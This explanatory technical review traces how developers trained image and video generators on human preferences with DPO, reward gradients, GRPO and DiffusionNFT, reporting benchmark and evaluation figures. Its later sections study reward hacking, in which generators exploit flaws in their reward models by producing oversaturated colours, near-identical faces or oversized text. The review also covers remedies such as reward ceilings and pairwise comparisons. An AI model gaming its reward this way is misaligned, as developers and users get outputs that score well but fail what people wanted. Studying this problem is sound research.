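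The developers also trained the refiner on human preferences. It took the low-resolution clip as input, several reward models scored the enlarged result, and the developers maximized a weighted sum of the scores. They trained the accelerated refiner, which distillation had already cut to a few sampling steps. Training after distillation helps because customers use the accelerated version, and distillation might undo some of the improvements made before it. The developers also used human preferences when distilling the main model. A second network learned from preference data to recognize outputs that people favoured, and guided the faster student model toward them.

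The developers also trained the prompt rewriter with DPO, but for a different purpose than in Seedream 2.0. After supervised fine-tuning, the rewriter sometimes changed the meaning of a request, so they trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites.

On June 10, 2025, Seedance 1.0 led both video rankings at Artificial Analysis. In text-to-video, it had 1314 points against 1253 for Google's Veo 3, which implies voters would prefer it in about 59 of 100 comparisons. For clips that start from a picture, its 125-point lead implies about 67 of 100. As with Seedream 2.0, the ranking doesn't show how much preference training contributed compared with the rest of the work, which included filtering the training videos for quality and safety.

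### One reward model for several editing tasks

A single score is harder to define for image editing. *OneReward* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance trained Seedream 3.0 Fill, a model that changes only the part of a picture the user marks. The model can add an object there, write text, extend the picture beyond its borders, or remove something. These tasks conflict, because a well-drawn new object is a success only if the user didn't ask for a removal. An ordinary reward model also tends to score the whole picture, most of which has not changed.

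When criteria disagreed, Gong and colleagues did the opposite of the Seedance team and kept the conflicting labels in the data. They generated candidates with varied settings, such as the number of sampling steps and the guidance weight, and showed annotators four at a time. Annotators picked the best and the worst separately for each criterion: structure, consistency with the surroundings, match to the text, and aesthetics. For removals, they judged only removal quality. One image could win on match to the text and lose on consistency, and Gong and colleagues note that DPO has no clear winner to train on in such a case.

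To learn from these labels, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM from Alibaba. Each question named the task and the criterion and asked whether the first of two images was better. They trained on every pair in both orders:

L = −½ [ log P(yes | winner first) + log P(no | loser first) ]

A model that favoured the first image would do badly on half of these questions. On test pairs, the reward model matched annotators' judgements of removal quality 85% of the time. For how well the image matched the text, agreement was 84% for filling and 80% for extending, but for aesthetics it was only 71 to 72%. Gong and colleagues suggest that pre-training on images with text makes a VLM more sensitive to whether the two match than to visual quality.

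To train the generator, they kept a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The copy draws a reference picture, the model in training draws its own from different noise, and the reward model compares the two. The loss for each criterion is

L = max( 0, λ − P(yes | new picture, reference) )

where λ is a ceiling on the reward. If λ were 0.9, a probability of 0.7 would give a loss of 0.2, while a probability of 0.93 would give zero and no further push. The developers average the loss over the task's criteria. They set the ceiling to prevent reward hacking, since a generator gains nothing from pushing a score that is already high still higher.

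A frozen reference becomes easy to beat as training proceeds, and Gong and colleagues think this can also lead to reward hacking. In a second version, they replaced it with a running average of the model being trained, so the reference improves along with the model. This also saves memory because training no longer needs a separate reference model. They support the second version with example pictures but no measurements, and they did not test what the ceiling contributes.

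Forty people judged the results. They found 69% of Seedream's fills usable, against 52% for the best competitor, Higgsfield. For removals, the figures were 82% for Seedream and 74% for Adobe Photoshop. When users extended a picture without a prompt, Seedream led Ideogram by 88% to 74%, but with a prompt the lead was only 65% to 63%. People also preferred the trained model to the untrained base model on every task, which is more direct evidence about the training.

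Participants gave Seedream the lowest score for matching the original picture's style in both kinds of extension. This may be because the training criteria don't include style by name, and consistency covers only colour, texture and lighting. Gong and colleagues leave the problem to later work on annotation and training.

### How RewardDance scores an image

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, published in September, supply many of the measurements that the Seedream 3.0 and Seedance 1.0 reports had left out. They too work at ByteDance. Their reward model receives two images, the prompt, and an instruction that lists the criteria, including whether the right objects are present and whether any text is correct. The reward is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked if the new image is better than a reference image:

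r = P(yes | new image, reference image, prompt, instruction)

The choice of reference image matters because the reward is a probability, so it levels off as it approaches 1. If the reward is r = σ(z), its slope with respect to z is r(1 − r), which is 0.25 when the two images are equally good and about 0.01 when the new image has a 99% chance of winning. A poor reference therefore leaves the generator with almost no signal to learn from.

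Wu and colleagues used a best-of-N method to get good references. Before preference training, the generator produces N images for each prompt. The reward model compares them in pairs, and the images with the most wins become the references. Human evaluators then checked whether Seedream 3.0's images for 240 prompts contained the requested elements. The model scored 83.6 out of 100 when the references were the top two of 16 images, 83.1 with the top two of six, 82.7 with the top two of two, and 80.6 with the bottom two of 16.

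Wu and colleagues also trained the reward model to explain its answers, using explanations written by a stronger ByteDance model. The reward model gives its answer before the explanation, so preference training needs only the probability of one word and can skip the rest. Training on explanations raised the 8-billion-parameter reward model's score from 81.6 to 83.6.

In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the size of the reward model from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters, starting from InternVL, an open family of VLMs. They used each version to train three generators with ReFL: Seedream 3.0, Seedance 1.0, and FLUX.1-dev, an image model from Black Forest Labs that anyone can download. They also measured each reward model's accuracy on 2,500 pairs held out from its own data and on more than 4,000 unfamiliar pairs from public datasets such as ImageReward.

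| Reward model | Accuracy, own data | Accuracy, unfamiliar data | Seedream 3.0 | FLUX.1-dev | Text-to-video margin | Image-to-video margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74.1 | 67.0 | – | – |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 | 70.7 | +28% | +29% |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 | 72.4 | +32% | +34% |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 | 72.2 | +41% | +37% |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 | 73.0 | +45% | +41% |
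| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 | 73.6 | +49% | +47% |

The video figures are margins of preference over Seedance 1.0 before preference training. Evaluators judged whether each new clip was better, the same or worse at matching its text. The margin is the number of better clips minus the number of worse ones, divided by the total. If 60 of 100 clips were better, 29 the same and 11 worse, the margin would be +49%.

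The benefit of a larger reward model depended on the generator. FLUX.1-dev made more than half of its total gain with the smallest reward model, while Seedream 3.0 gained only 0.8 points with the smallest and 10.7 with the largest. When the reward model grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters, a version of Seedream with about a fifth of the parameters gained 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 for the full model. Wu and colleagues infer that larger generators need larger reward models. That fits the Seedream results, since a weak reward model can't do much to improve a generator if it can't detect the generator's mistakes.

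They also argue that a reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data predicts the final result better than its accuracy on its own kind of data. This holds for Seedream 3.0. The 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 2-billion one on its own data but more accurate on unfamiliar pairs, and it trained a much better generator. The video results follow the same order. For FLUX.1-dev, however, the ranking of the five results matches accuracy on the reward models' own data, although the 2-billion and 4-billion versions differ by only 0.2 points. The 4-billion and 8-billion models were also nearly equal on unfamiliar pairs, yet the larger one gave Seedream 2.1 points more. Five reward models are too few to establish a rule, but the idea is reasonable because preference training moves the generator toward pictures unlike any the annotators saw.

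A reward model can also improve pictures without any training of the generator. In another test, the program started several pictures from different noise. At each stage, a simpler version of the reward model, which scores one image at a time without a reference, discarded the less promising ones. With the largest reward model, this raised Seedream 3.0's score from 74.1 to 80.5, about 60% of the gain from training. But this method requires extra computation for every picture a customer requests, whereas ByteDance only has to train the generator once.

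### The claim to have solved reward hacking

Wu and colleagues write that they "resolve the persistent challenge of 'reward hacking'" with large reward models. Their evidence is the variance of the reward during training. With the 1-billion- and 2-billion-parameter reward models, scores converged to a narrow range, which they interpret as the generator settling on uniform pictures that all score well. With the 26-billion-parameter model, scores stayed widely spread until late in training, which they take as a sign that the generator was still exploring.

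Variance in scores is only an indirect sign of variety in pictures. If scores range from 0 to 1 and average m, their variance can't exceed m(1 − m), which is 0.24 when the average is 0.6 but less than 0.05 when it is 0.95. Scores will therefore bunch together whenever a generator beats its references almost every time, whether by making better pictures or by exploiting the reward model. A stricter reward model will leave them more spread out. The spread may also come from the prompts, since some are harder than others. A generator that had learned to exploit the reward model on half of its prompts would also show high variance.

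The human evaluations are better evidence. Seedream's score rose from 74.1 to 84.8 when people checked its pictures, so the generator did not merely learn to raise the reward model's scores. But they checked whether the picture showed what the prompt asked for. A model could improve on that measure while its colours became harsher or its faces more alike, the kinds of damage researchers had seen in 2023. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they focused mainly on alignment with the prompt and left motion and aesthetics to future work.

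The paper also attributes part of the resistance to reward hacking to the "yes" format, and describes reward models with a regression head as very susceptible to hacking. At equal size, the two kinds gave similar results. An 8-billion-parameter reward model with a regression head raised Seedream 3.0's score from 74.1 to 80.7. Changing to the "yes" format gave 81.0, and adding reference images gave 81.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a large VLM at all. On FLUX.1-dev the corresponding scores were 70.8, 71.6 and 73.0, so the reference images helped more there. Seedream's 6.6-point gain with the regression head suggests that it didn't lead to serious hacking, unless the evaluation couldn't detect the damage.

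The use of gradients is another reason for doubt. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) compares reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which a change too small to notice makes a classifier give a wrong answer. A gradient shows which small changes to the pixels would raise the score most, including changes that no viewer would consider an improvement.

To test this, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured how far the score dropped when they altered each picture slightly in the direction that lowered the score most. The larger the drop, the lower the pictures scored on two other preference models, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. The experiment used a small CLIP-based reward model, so it doesn't establish that a reward model with 26 billion parameters has the same weakness. But Wu and colleagues also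 trained with reward gradients, and we can't tell from the variance of the scores whether their model has it.

RewardDance gives good evidence that larger reward models make generators follow prompts better. Testing whether they also prevent reward hacking would require other measurements, such as human ratings of texture and realism throughout training and a direct measure of how much images generated from the same prompt differ.

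### Shorter reports from September 2025

ByteDance's product reports became less informative after Seedance 1.0. Seedream 4.0, from September 2025, combined image generation and editing in one model, which ByteDance trained on both tasks together at every stage after pre-training. *Seedream 4.0* (2025) reports that continued training mainly improved how well the model followed editing instructions, and that supervised fine-tuning made edited pictures more consistent with the originals. It lists preference training as the next stage but describes neither the reward models nor the algorithm. The model ranked first for text-to-image at Artificial Analysis with 1220 points and tied Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for editing with 1198.

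Seedance 1.5 pro, from December 2025, generates sound together with video. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) has no section on training and covers preference training in a single bullet point. It reports that reward models for several dimensions improved motion, visual aesthetics and audio quality, and that engineering work made this stage of training almost three times as fast. ByteDance disclosed nothing about how it trained the later Seedance 2.0.

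In the section on evaluation, the developers observe that several leading video models, which they don't name, produce slow motion to make clips look more stable, at the expense of expressive movement. They don't trace this to preference training, but a generator would learn to do it from a reward that penalizes visible faults and gives too little credit for movement. The developers responded by putting more emphasis on vividness, which their expert evaluators had already scored for Seedance 1.0 as part of motion quality.

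That bullet point cites, among its few references, RewardDance, which used ReFL, and two papers on GRPO, which ByteDance had ranked below its own method in June. Readers can't tell from these references which algorithm trained Seedance 1.5 pro.

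## Group-based reinforcement learning spreads through the industry, 2025

Image companies took GRPO from language-model training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published it in 2024 as a way to train a language model on mathematics, and in May 2025 two groups adapted it to flow-matching models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) came from university researchers working with Kuaishou staff, and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu et al., 2025) came from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong. According to *DanceGRPO*, production models at the time relied mostly on DPO and ReFL because earlier policy-gradient methods such as DDPO were unstable in large-scale training.

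### Comparing pictures within a group

For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of pictures, called rollouts, and scores them all. It needs only the value of the reward, as DDPO does, so the score can come from a learned model or from a fixed rule. The advantage of picture i is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − group mean ) / group standard deviation

Suppose four pictures receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is √0.05, or 0.2236. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two pictures more probable and the first two less probable, and gives the best and worst pictures three times as much weight as the middle two.

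PPO, the older algorithm, usually trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the reward's scale, but it also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce the same four advantages as rewards of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, even if the smaller differences are only errors in the reward model.

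Like DDPO, GRPO usually updates the model several times on each batch of pictures and corrects for how the model has changed since it made them. The correction is the ratio of each sampling step's probability under the current model to its probability under the old one:

ρ = p_new(x′ | xₜ, c) / p_old(x′ | xₜ, c)

Here x′ is the slightly cleaner picture that followed xₜ. This ratio is useless with the ordinary flow-matching sampler because the sampler is deterministic. Each xₜ has only one possible successor, and a model with slightly different weights would have produced a different one. Liu and colleagues note that computing probabilities for such a sampler is possible but takes a lot of computation. They consider the lack of exploration a bigger problem, because only the starting noise is random.

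### Adding noise at each step

Both papers solve this by replacing the ordinary differential equation with a stochastic one, which adds a little random noise at every step. With step length Δ and fresh noise z, the new sampling step is

x′ = xₜ − Δ v − Δ (σ²/2t) [ xₜ + (1 − t) v ] + σ√Δ z

The first two terms are the ordinary sampling step. The expression in square brackets is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture. In the earlier example, where the mix was 0.5, t was 0.25 and the velocity was −1.2, the expression gives 0.5 + 0.75 × (−1.2) = −0.4, the correct noise value. The sampler therefore removes slightly more of the old noise than usual and adds new noise in its place.

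For a small step, the extra noise removal lowers the variance of the picture by about Δσ² and the fresh noise raises it by Δσ², so the two effects roughly cancel. Liu and colleagues also prove that the whole distribution of noisy pictures is unchanged at every t if the steps are very small and the velocity is exact. The pre-trained network can therefore use the new sampler without retraining.

As in DDPO, the next picture now follows a normal distribution. Its mean μ is everything in the formula except the last term, and its variance is σ²Δ. This gives the ratio:

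log ρ = ( ‖x′ − μ_old‖² − ‖x′ − μ_new‖² ) / 2σ²Δ

Liu and colleagues set σ, which controls the amount of noise, to a√(t/(1 − t)), with a = 0.7. Halfway through a ten-step sample, the noise added in one step has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √0.1, or about 0.22. Learning was slow with a = 0.1 because the pictures in a group differed too little. Too much noise ruined the pictures, so they all received zero reward and training failed.

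GRPO combines the advantage and the ratio in an objective that training tries to raise:

J = average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) A ) − β × KL

The average covers every picture and sampling step, and all the steps of a picture share its advantage. The function clip keeps ρ between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. If δ is 0.2 and the best picture in the example has a step with ρ = 1.3, the unclipped value is 1.3 × 1.34 = 1.74 and the clipped value is 1.2 × 1.34 = 1.61. The objective uses the smaller value, which would not change if ρ rose further, so making that step more probable gains nothing. For the worst picture, making a step less probable gains nothing once ρ falls below 0.8. If ρ has instead risen to 1.3 for that picture, the smaller value is the unclipped −1.74, so training can still make the step less probable.

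### Results and costs of the first two versions

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model with 2.5 billion parameters, on one reward at a time. Two of the three rewards were rule-based. To score lettering, a program read the text in the picture and counted the edits needed to correct it. A sign that should read "COFFEE" but reads "COFEE" needs one edit, and the correct word has six letters, so the reward is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Accuracy on this task rose from 59% to 92%.

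The other rule came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. The model's score rose from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. Training and testing used the same kind of check, although the test prompts were new. But the model also improved on tasks outside its training. It was trained to draw two to four objects, and its accuracy with five or six rose from 13% to 48%. On a separate benchmark, its score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while its score for texture fell slightly.

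These runs used 24 Nvidia A800 processors, generated 24 pictures per prompt and trained only LoRA matrices. Generating the pictures takes much of the time, so Liu and colleagues used ten sampling steps during training instead of the 40 they used for the finished model. This made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Ten-step pictures have blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO can still use them because it only compares the pictures within a group.

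Xue and colleagues started all pictures for a prompt from the same noise, because different starting noise made video training unstable and led to reward hacking. They skipped a random 40% of the sampling steps when updating the model. They computed advantages separately for each reward model and then added them, so that a reward with a larger scale would not dominate. They left out the KL penalty after finding that it made little difference, whereas Liu and colleagues kept it to protect quality and variety, even though this made training longer.

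Xue and colleagues compared four training methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and scored the results with HPS-v2.1, which had also served as the reward. The original model scored 0.239. DPO raised this to 0.241, DDPO to 0.297, ReFL to 0.357 and GRPO to 0.365. GRPO's advantage over ReFL is small, and in June, one month later, ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 team ranked its own version of reward gradients above GRPO. The two teams used different models and rewards, so both findings may be correct. For video, Xue and colleagues consider GRPO more practical than ReFL, which needs a differentiable reward model and uses a lot of memory.

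Xue and colleagues had difficulty finding a good reward model for video. One candidate gave unstable scores, and another gave reasonable overall scores but inaccurate ones for individual qualities. They chose VideoAlign, which scores visual quality, motion quality and match to the text, and was developed by several of the researchers behind Flow-GRPO. They left out the text score because it was unstable. After training, the open model HunyuanVideo's visual quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03, and its motion quality score rose from 1.37 to 3.85.

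Xue and colleagues describe these as gains of 56% and 181%. The percentages mean little because learned preference scores generally have no natural zero, and because the models were trained to raise their VideoAlign scores. Human artists provide better evidence. They consistently preferred the trained models' output on 240 image prompts and on 200 prompts for each of two kinds of video. Training used eight H800 processors for Stable Diffusion, 32 for larger image models and 64 for text-to-video models.

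### DiffusionNFT returns to the denoising loss

In *DiffusionNFT*, published in September 2025, Zheng, Chen and colleagues ask whether the noisy sampler is necessary. Their analysis of GRPO helps to explain why it takes so much computation. At each step, GRPO adds random noise in many directions, finds out which of them led to higher rewards, and moves the model that way. They show that, on average, this approximates the gradient of the reward, which ReFL computes directly. GRPO therefore needs many pictures to get a reliable estimate.

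DiffusionNFT also generates a group of pictures for each prompt, but it can use any sampler, including the ordinary deterministic one. It converts each raw reward into a number r between 0 and 1:

r = ½ + ½ clip( (raw reward − group mean) / Z, −1, 1 )

Z sets the scale. If Z is 0.2236, the standard deviation in the earlier example, the four rewards become 0, 0.28, 0.72 and 1.

The program then treats each finished picture x₀ like a training image in pre-training, with fresh noise ε and the usual target velocity ε − x₀. Let v_old be the prediction of the model that generated the pictures and v the prediction of the model in training. DiffusionNFT constructs two more predictions from them:

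v_good = v_old + β (v − v_old)

v_bad = v_old − β (v − v_old)

One moves from the old prediction toward the new one, and the other moves the same distance the opposite way. The loss applies the ordinary squared error to both, weighted by the reward:

L = average of [ r ‖v_good − (ε − x₀)‖² + (1 − r) ‖v_bad − (ε − x₀)‖² ]

To see what this does, write d for the change in the prediction, v − v_old, and e for the old model's error, (ε − x₀) − v_old. The two terms become r‖βd − e‖² and (1 − r)‖βd + e‖². Multiplying out the squares gives

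L = average of [ β² ‖d‖² − 2β (2r − 1) d · e + ‖e‖² ]

The last term doesn't depend on the model in training. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives the best change for each noisy mix:

d = average of (2r − 1) e / β

where the average covers all pictures that could have produced the mix. A picture with r above ½ pulls the prediction toward its own velocity, and a picture with r below ½ pushes it away. Suppose β is 1, the old prediction was −1.0 and the correct velocity for some picture is −1.2, so that e is −0.2. Considered alone, the picture would move the prediction to −1.2 if r were 1, to −1.09 if r were 0.72, and to −0.8 if r were 0. At r = ½ it would have no effect.

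Zheng and colleagues also explain why this should improve the model. They treat r as the probability that a picture belongs to an imaginary set of good pictures. Let v⁺ be what a model trained only on that set would predict, and let α be the share of good pictures among those that could have produced the mix. Then d equals (2α/β)(v⁺ − v_old), so the model moves from its old prediction toward v⁺. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it.

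DiffusionNFT needs to learn from bad pictures as well as good ones. Without the v_bad term, rewards collapsed almost immediately. RAFT, which learned only from high-scoring pictures, also got worse with training. DiffusionNFT can also become unstable if the model that generates the pictures changes too quickly, so Zheng and colleagues update that model as a running average of the one being trained.

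They tested the method on the same Stable Diffusion model that Liu and colleagues had used, with 48 prompts per round and 24 pictures per prompt. A thousand rounds therefore require more than a million pictures. In tests that started both methods from the base model without guidance, DiffusionNFT reached slightly higher rewards in fewer rounds:

| Training reward | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|
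| GenEval | 0.97 after 4,000 rounds | 0.98 after 1,000 |
| Lettering accuracy | 0.96 after 1,000 | 0.97 after 150 |
| PickScore | 23.62 after 4,000 | 24.03 after 2,000 |

Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast in wall-clock time across four tasks. They don't state how many processors they used, so the total computation is unknown.

Part of the saving comes from dropping classifier-free guidance, which halves the number of network passes. The base model scored 0.24 on GenEval without guidance and 0.63 with it, but after training it scored above 0.63 without guidance. However, GenEval prompts describe simple arrangements of common objects, so they would not reveal the loss of styles and well-known faces that Alibaba later saw when training without guidance.

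After training on one reward, the model that scored 0.98 on GenEval did worse on PickScore and HPS-v2.1 than the original model with guidance. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained another version on five rewards in turn. After 1,700 rounds, it scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on lettering, and beat FLUX.1-dev, a model almost five times as large, on three scorers not used in training. They present automatic scores and example pictures but no human ratings, so it is unclear whether people would agree with the scorers.

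### Alibaba and Tencent put DPO first

The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes explosive growth in GRPO from mid-2025, with versions for video, speech, 3D objects and robot control. Alibaba described its use of GRPO in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) and *Z-Image* (2025), and Tencent described its own in *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) and *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025). Kandinsky Lab, a Russian developer, chose reward gradients instead for the image model in *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025).

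| Model | Date | Preference training, in order | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | August | DPO, then GRPO | DPO for most of the training, GRPO for small refinements |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | September | DPO, then MixGRPO, then SRPO and ReDA | First fewer distortions, then better match to the text and aesthetics, then realism and clarity |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, video from a picture | November | Online reinforcement learning with MixGRPO's sampler | Fewer artifacts and better motion |
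| Z-Image | November | DPO, then GRPO | DPO for objective qualities, GRPO for further refinement |
| Kandinsky 5.0 Image Lite | November | DRaFT | Visual quality and realism |

Three of the four models from Alibaba and Tencent were trained with DPO before GRPO. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* gives as the main reason that DPO needs less computation. DPO can learn from stored pairs, while GRPO has to generate and score new pictures throughout training.

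Running DPO before GRPO also makes sense because DPO can first reduce serious faults. If most pictures in a group have a fault such as a distorted body, the advantages will mainly reflect that fault. Once the model has learned to avoid it, subtler differences determine the ranking. HunyuanImage 3.0 fits this explanation, since Tencent used DPO to address artifacts and physical distortions before using MixGRPO to improve realism and aesthetic appeal. For Z-Image, Alibaba similarly began with what it calls objective dimensions, presumably qualities with a right and a wrong answer.

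Alibaba also used reinforcement learning while distilling Z-Image to work in fewer steps, to improve the faster model's abilities. ByteDance had similarly applied preference training to the accelerated refiner in Seedance 1.0.

### Tencent's additions

MixGRPO reduces the computation GRPO requires by adding noise during only a short window of sampling steps for each picture and running the deterministic sampler for the rest. GRPO then needs probability ratios only for the steps in the window. In an experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, *MixGRPO* (2025) used a window of four steps out of ten and moved it along by one step every 150 rounds, so that training covered different parts of the sampling process.

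The method also makes it easier to tell which steps are responsible for a picture's score. Ordinary Flow-GRPO adds noise at every step, so any of them could be the reason a picture scored well. With a window, only a few steps add noise, so the differences that noise makes to a picture must come from those steps. For the larger FLUX.1-dev, the researchers used 32 processors, 12 pictures per prompt and 25 sampling steps, and trained for at most 300 rounds.

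Tencent used both GRPO and reward gradients to train HunyuanImage 3.0. It first combined MixGRPO with private reward models that covered style, composition, lighting, distortions and other qualities. It then applied SRPO, which uses gradients to guide training toward realistic and attractive pictures and is therefore closer to ReFL than to GRPO. It also applied ReDA (reward distribution alignment), which reduces the difference between the model's output and a distribution of high-reward pictures.

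For HunyuanVideo 1.5, the developers varied the random seed and the guidance weight during training, which gave them a wider range of clips to compare. In DanceGRPO, by contrast, all outputs for a prompt started from the same noise. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* says that reinforcement learning improved every evaluation metric for video made from a picture, and motion realism most of all. The emphasis on motion agrees with what Xue and colleagues found for this task. The input picture largely fixes how the clip looks, so motion is the main thing that training can improve.

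GRPO's contribution to these products is hard to judge because the models go through several successive training stages. A high ranking for HunyuanImage 3.0, for example, could be due to DPO, MixGRPO, SRPO, ReDA or the data used in earlier training. The controlled experiments used smaller open models, and most of their results are scores from automatic judges. Kuaishou took part in the Flow-GRPO work, but that does not establish that the company trained its Kling models with the method.

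### Kandinsky 5.0 trains a reward model without human labels

All the learned reward models so far needed people to compare pictures, apart from a few special cases such as ByteDance's texture model. Kandinsky Lab avoided this step by assuming that, for the same description, a picture from its pre-trained model is worse than one from the model after supervised fine-tuning, and that both are worse than the real image in the fine-tuning set. Each description can therefore supply three labelled pairs without anyone comparing the pictures.

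Human taste still influences training through the real images, because annotators had chosen the 153,000 pictures in the fine-tuning set for qualities such as composition, lighting, colour and overall appeal. The assumption extends their judgement to pictures they never saw.

Kandinsky Lab used these pairs to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare two pictures and answer "yes" or "no", as in ByteDance's RewardDance. To train the generator, the developers compared each new picture with the real image for the same description:

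L = 1 − P(yes | new picture, real image, description) + 0.02 × KL

They followed DRaFT in passing gradients back through only the final steps, and used the last ten. They also tried comparing two generated pictures, and tried using the best of several generated pictures as the reference, a method that had worked well for ByteDance. Using the real image gave better results than either.

The method has a weakness that human labels would reduce. The reward model in effect acts as a detector of generated pictures, and it can separate them from real ones by any consistent difference, including camera noise or file compression, whether or not people care about it. The generator would then learn to imitate those traces. *Kandinsky 5.0* describes the method as adversarial. The assumption that fine-tuning improves pictures may also be wrong for individual pairs, since it can improve them on average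 and still make some worse.

Such a detector can also become too good, because the reward levels off near 0 as well as near 1, and a generator whose pictures almost always lose receives almost no signal. As the reward model's training continued, the developers saw its scores bunch together. They interpreted this as overfitting and chose the version from step 1,300 to avoid it.

They illustrate the effect on the generator with pictures from before and after each stage. Their human evaluations of the image model compare the finished version with FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, so the results can't show how much of its quality came from the reward model. Having people compare the generator's images from before and after this stage would be the natural test of whether the assumption can replace human labels.

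## How models exploited their rewards, and the first remedies, 2025 to 2026

GRPO and DiffusionNFT can train a generator against the same reward for thousands of rounds, and over that time the generator can learn to exploit the reward's flaws. From 2025, several research groups documented the damage and tested ways to prevent it. Most of these groups included staff from Tencent, Kuaishou or ByteDance.

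### What hacked images and videos look like

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained FLUX.1-dev on learned scorers such as HPSv2. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, trained the same model and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, mostly on rule-based rewards. Hong and colleagues used Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that builds a picture token by token, as a language model builds text. An older paper, *PRDP* (2024), reports what happened when DDPO ran without a KL penalty on an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt. The faults differed with the reward:

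| Reward | What the pictures came to look like | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Garish, oversaturated colours | Wang, Li and colleagues; Hong and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward, a VLM scorer | An unnaturally dark style | Wang, Li and colleagues |
| PickScore | Nearly the same face from every random seed, distorted body proportions | Wang, Liang and colleagues |
| Lettering accuracy | Text covering more and more of the picture, with little else in the scene | Wang, Liang and colleagues |
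| Object detector | Simple scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism | Hong and colleagues |
| Aesthetic score that ignores the prompt | Similar pictures for every prompt | *PRDP* |

Most of these faults arise from what the reward leaves out. A program that checks lettering scores only the words, so a generator can enlarge the text and drop the scenery without lowering its reward.

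Every reward that Hong and colleagues tried led to pictures with broken structures, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they tested existing scorers on 202 pairs of pictures in which only one of the two had such an artifact. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. ImageReward did best among the existing scorers with 68%, while a standard aesthetic score managed only 42%, so it usually rated the damaged picture higher. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, since a warped racket is still recognizable as a racket.

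Researchers have documented the faults of video models less thoroughly than those of image models. ByteDance noticed that leading video models slow down movement to make clips look stable, but nobody has shown experimentally that preference training causes this.

Companies report using some guards against reward exploitation in released models. ByteDance, for example, renewed its reward models and capped the reward, and Alibaba trained on only some of the sampling steps. The papers that proposed newer remedies tested them on models that anyone can download. Company staff co-wrote most of these papers, but the papers present the methods as research, not as accounts of how a product was made.

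### Tiny score differences and pairwise comparisons

Wang, Li and colleagues at Fudan University, Tencent's Hunyuan team and other institutions recorded an especially clear collapse in image quality. When they trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, using HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. When they used UnifiedReward instead, quality declined more slowly and the images gradually darkened.

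The researchers blame the way GRPO normalizes rewards. Pictures from the same prompt often look alike, so a scorer gives them almost the same score. After normalization, scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 give the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34). The researchers call this an illusory advantage. Random errors in the scores would largely cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias toward stronger colours would not. Normalization magnifies that bias when the pictures differ in little else. HPSv2's scores varied less within a group than UnifiedReward's, which is consistent with training collapsing sooner with HPSv2.

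Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A VLM compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons, which raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. For a group of 16, that time rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

To measure the results, they built UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts with explicit points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check in each picture:

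| Training reward | UniGenBench | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 22.88 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 23.02 |

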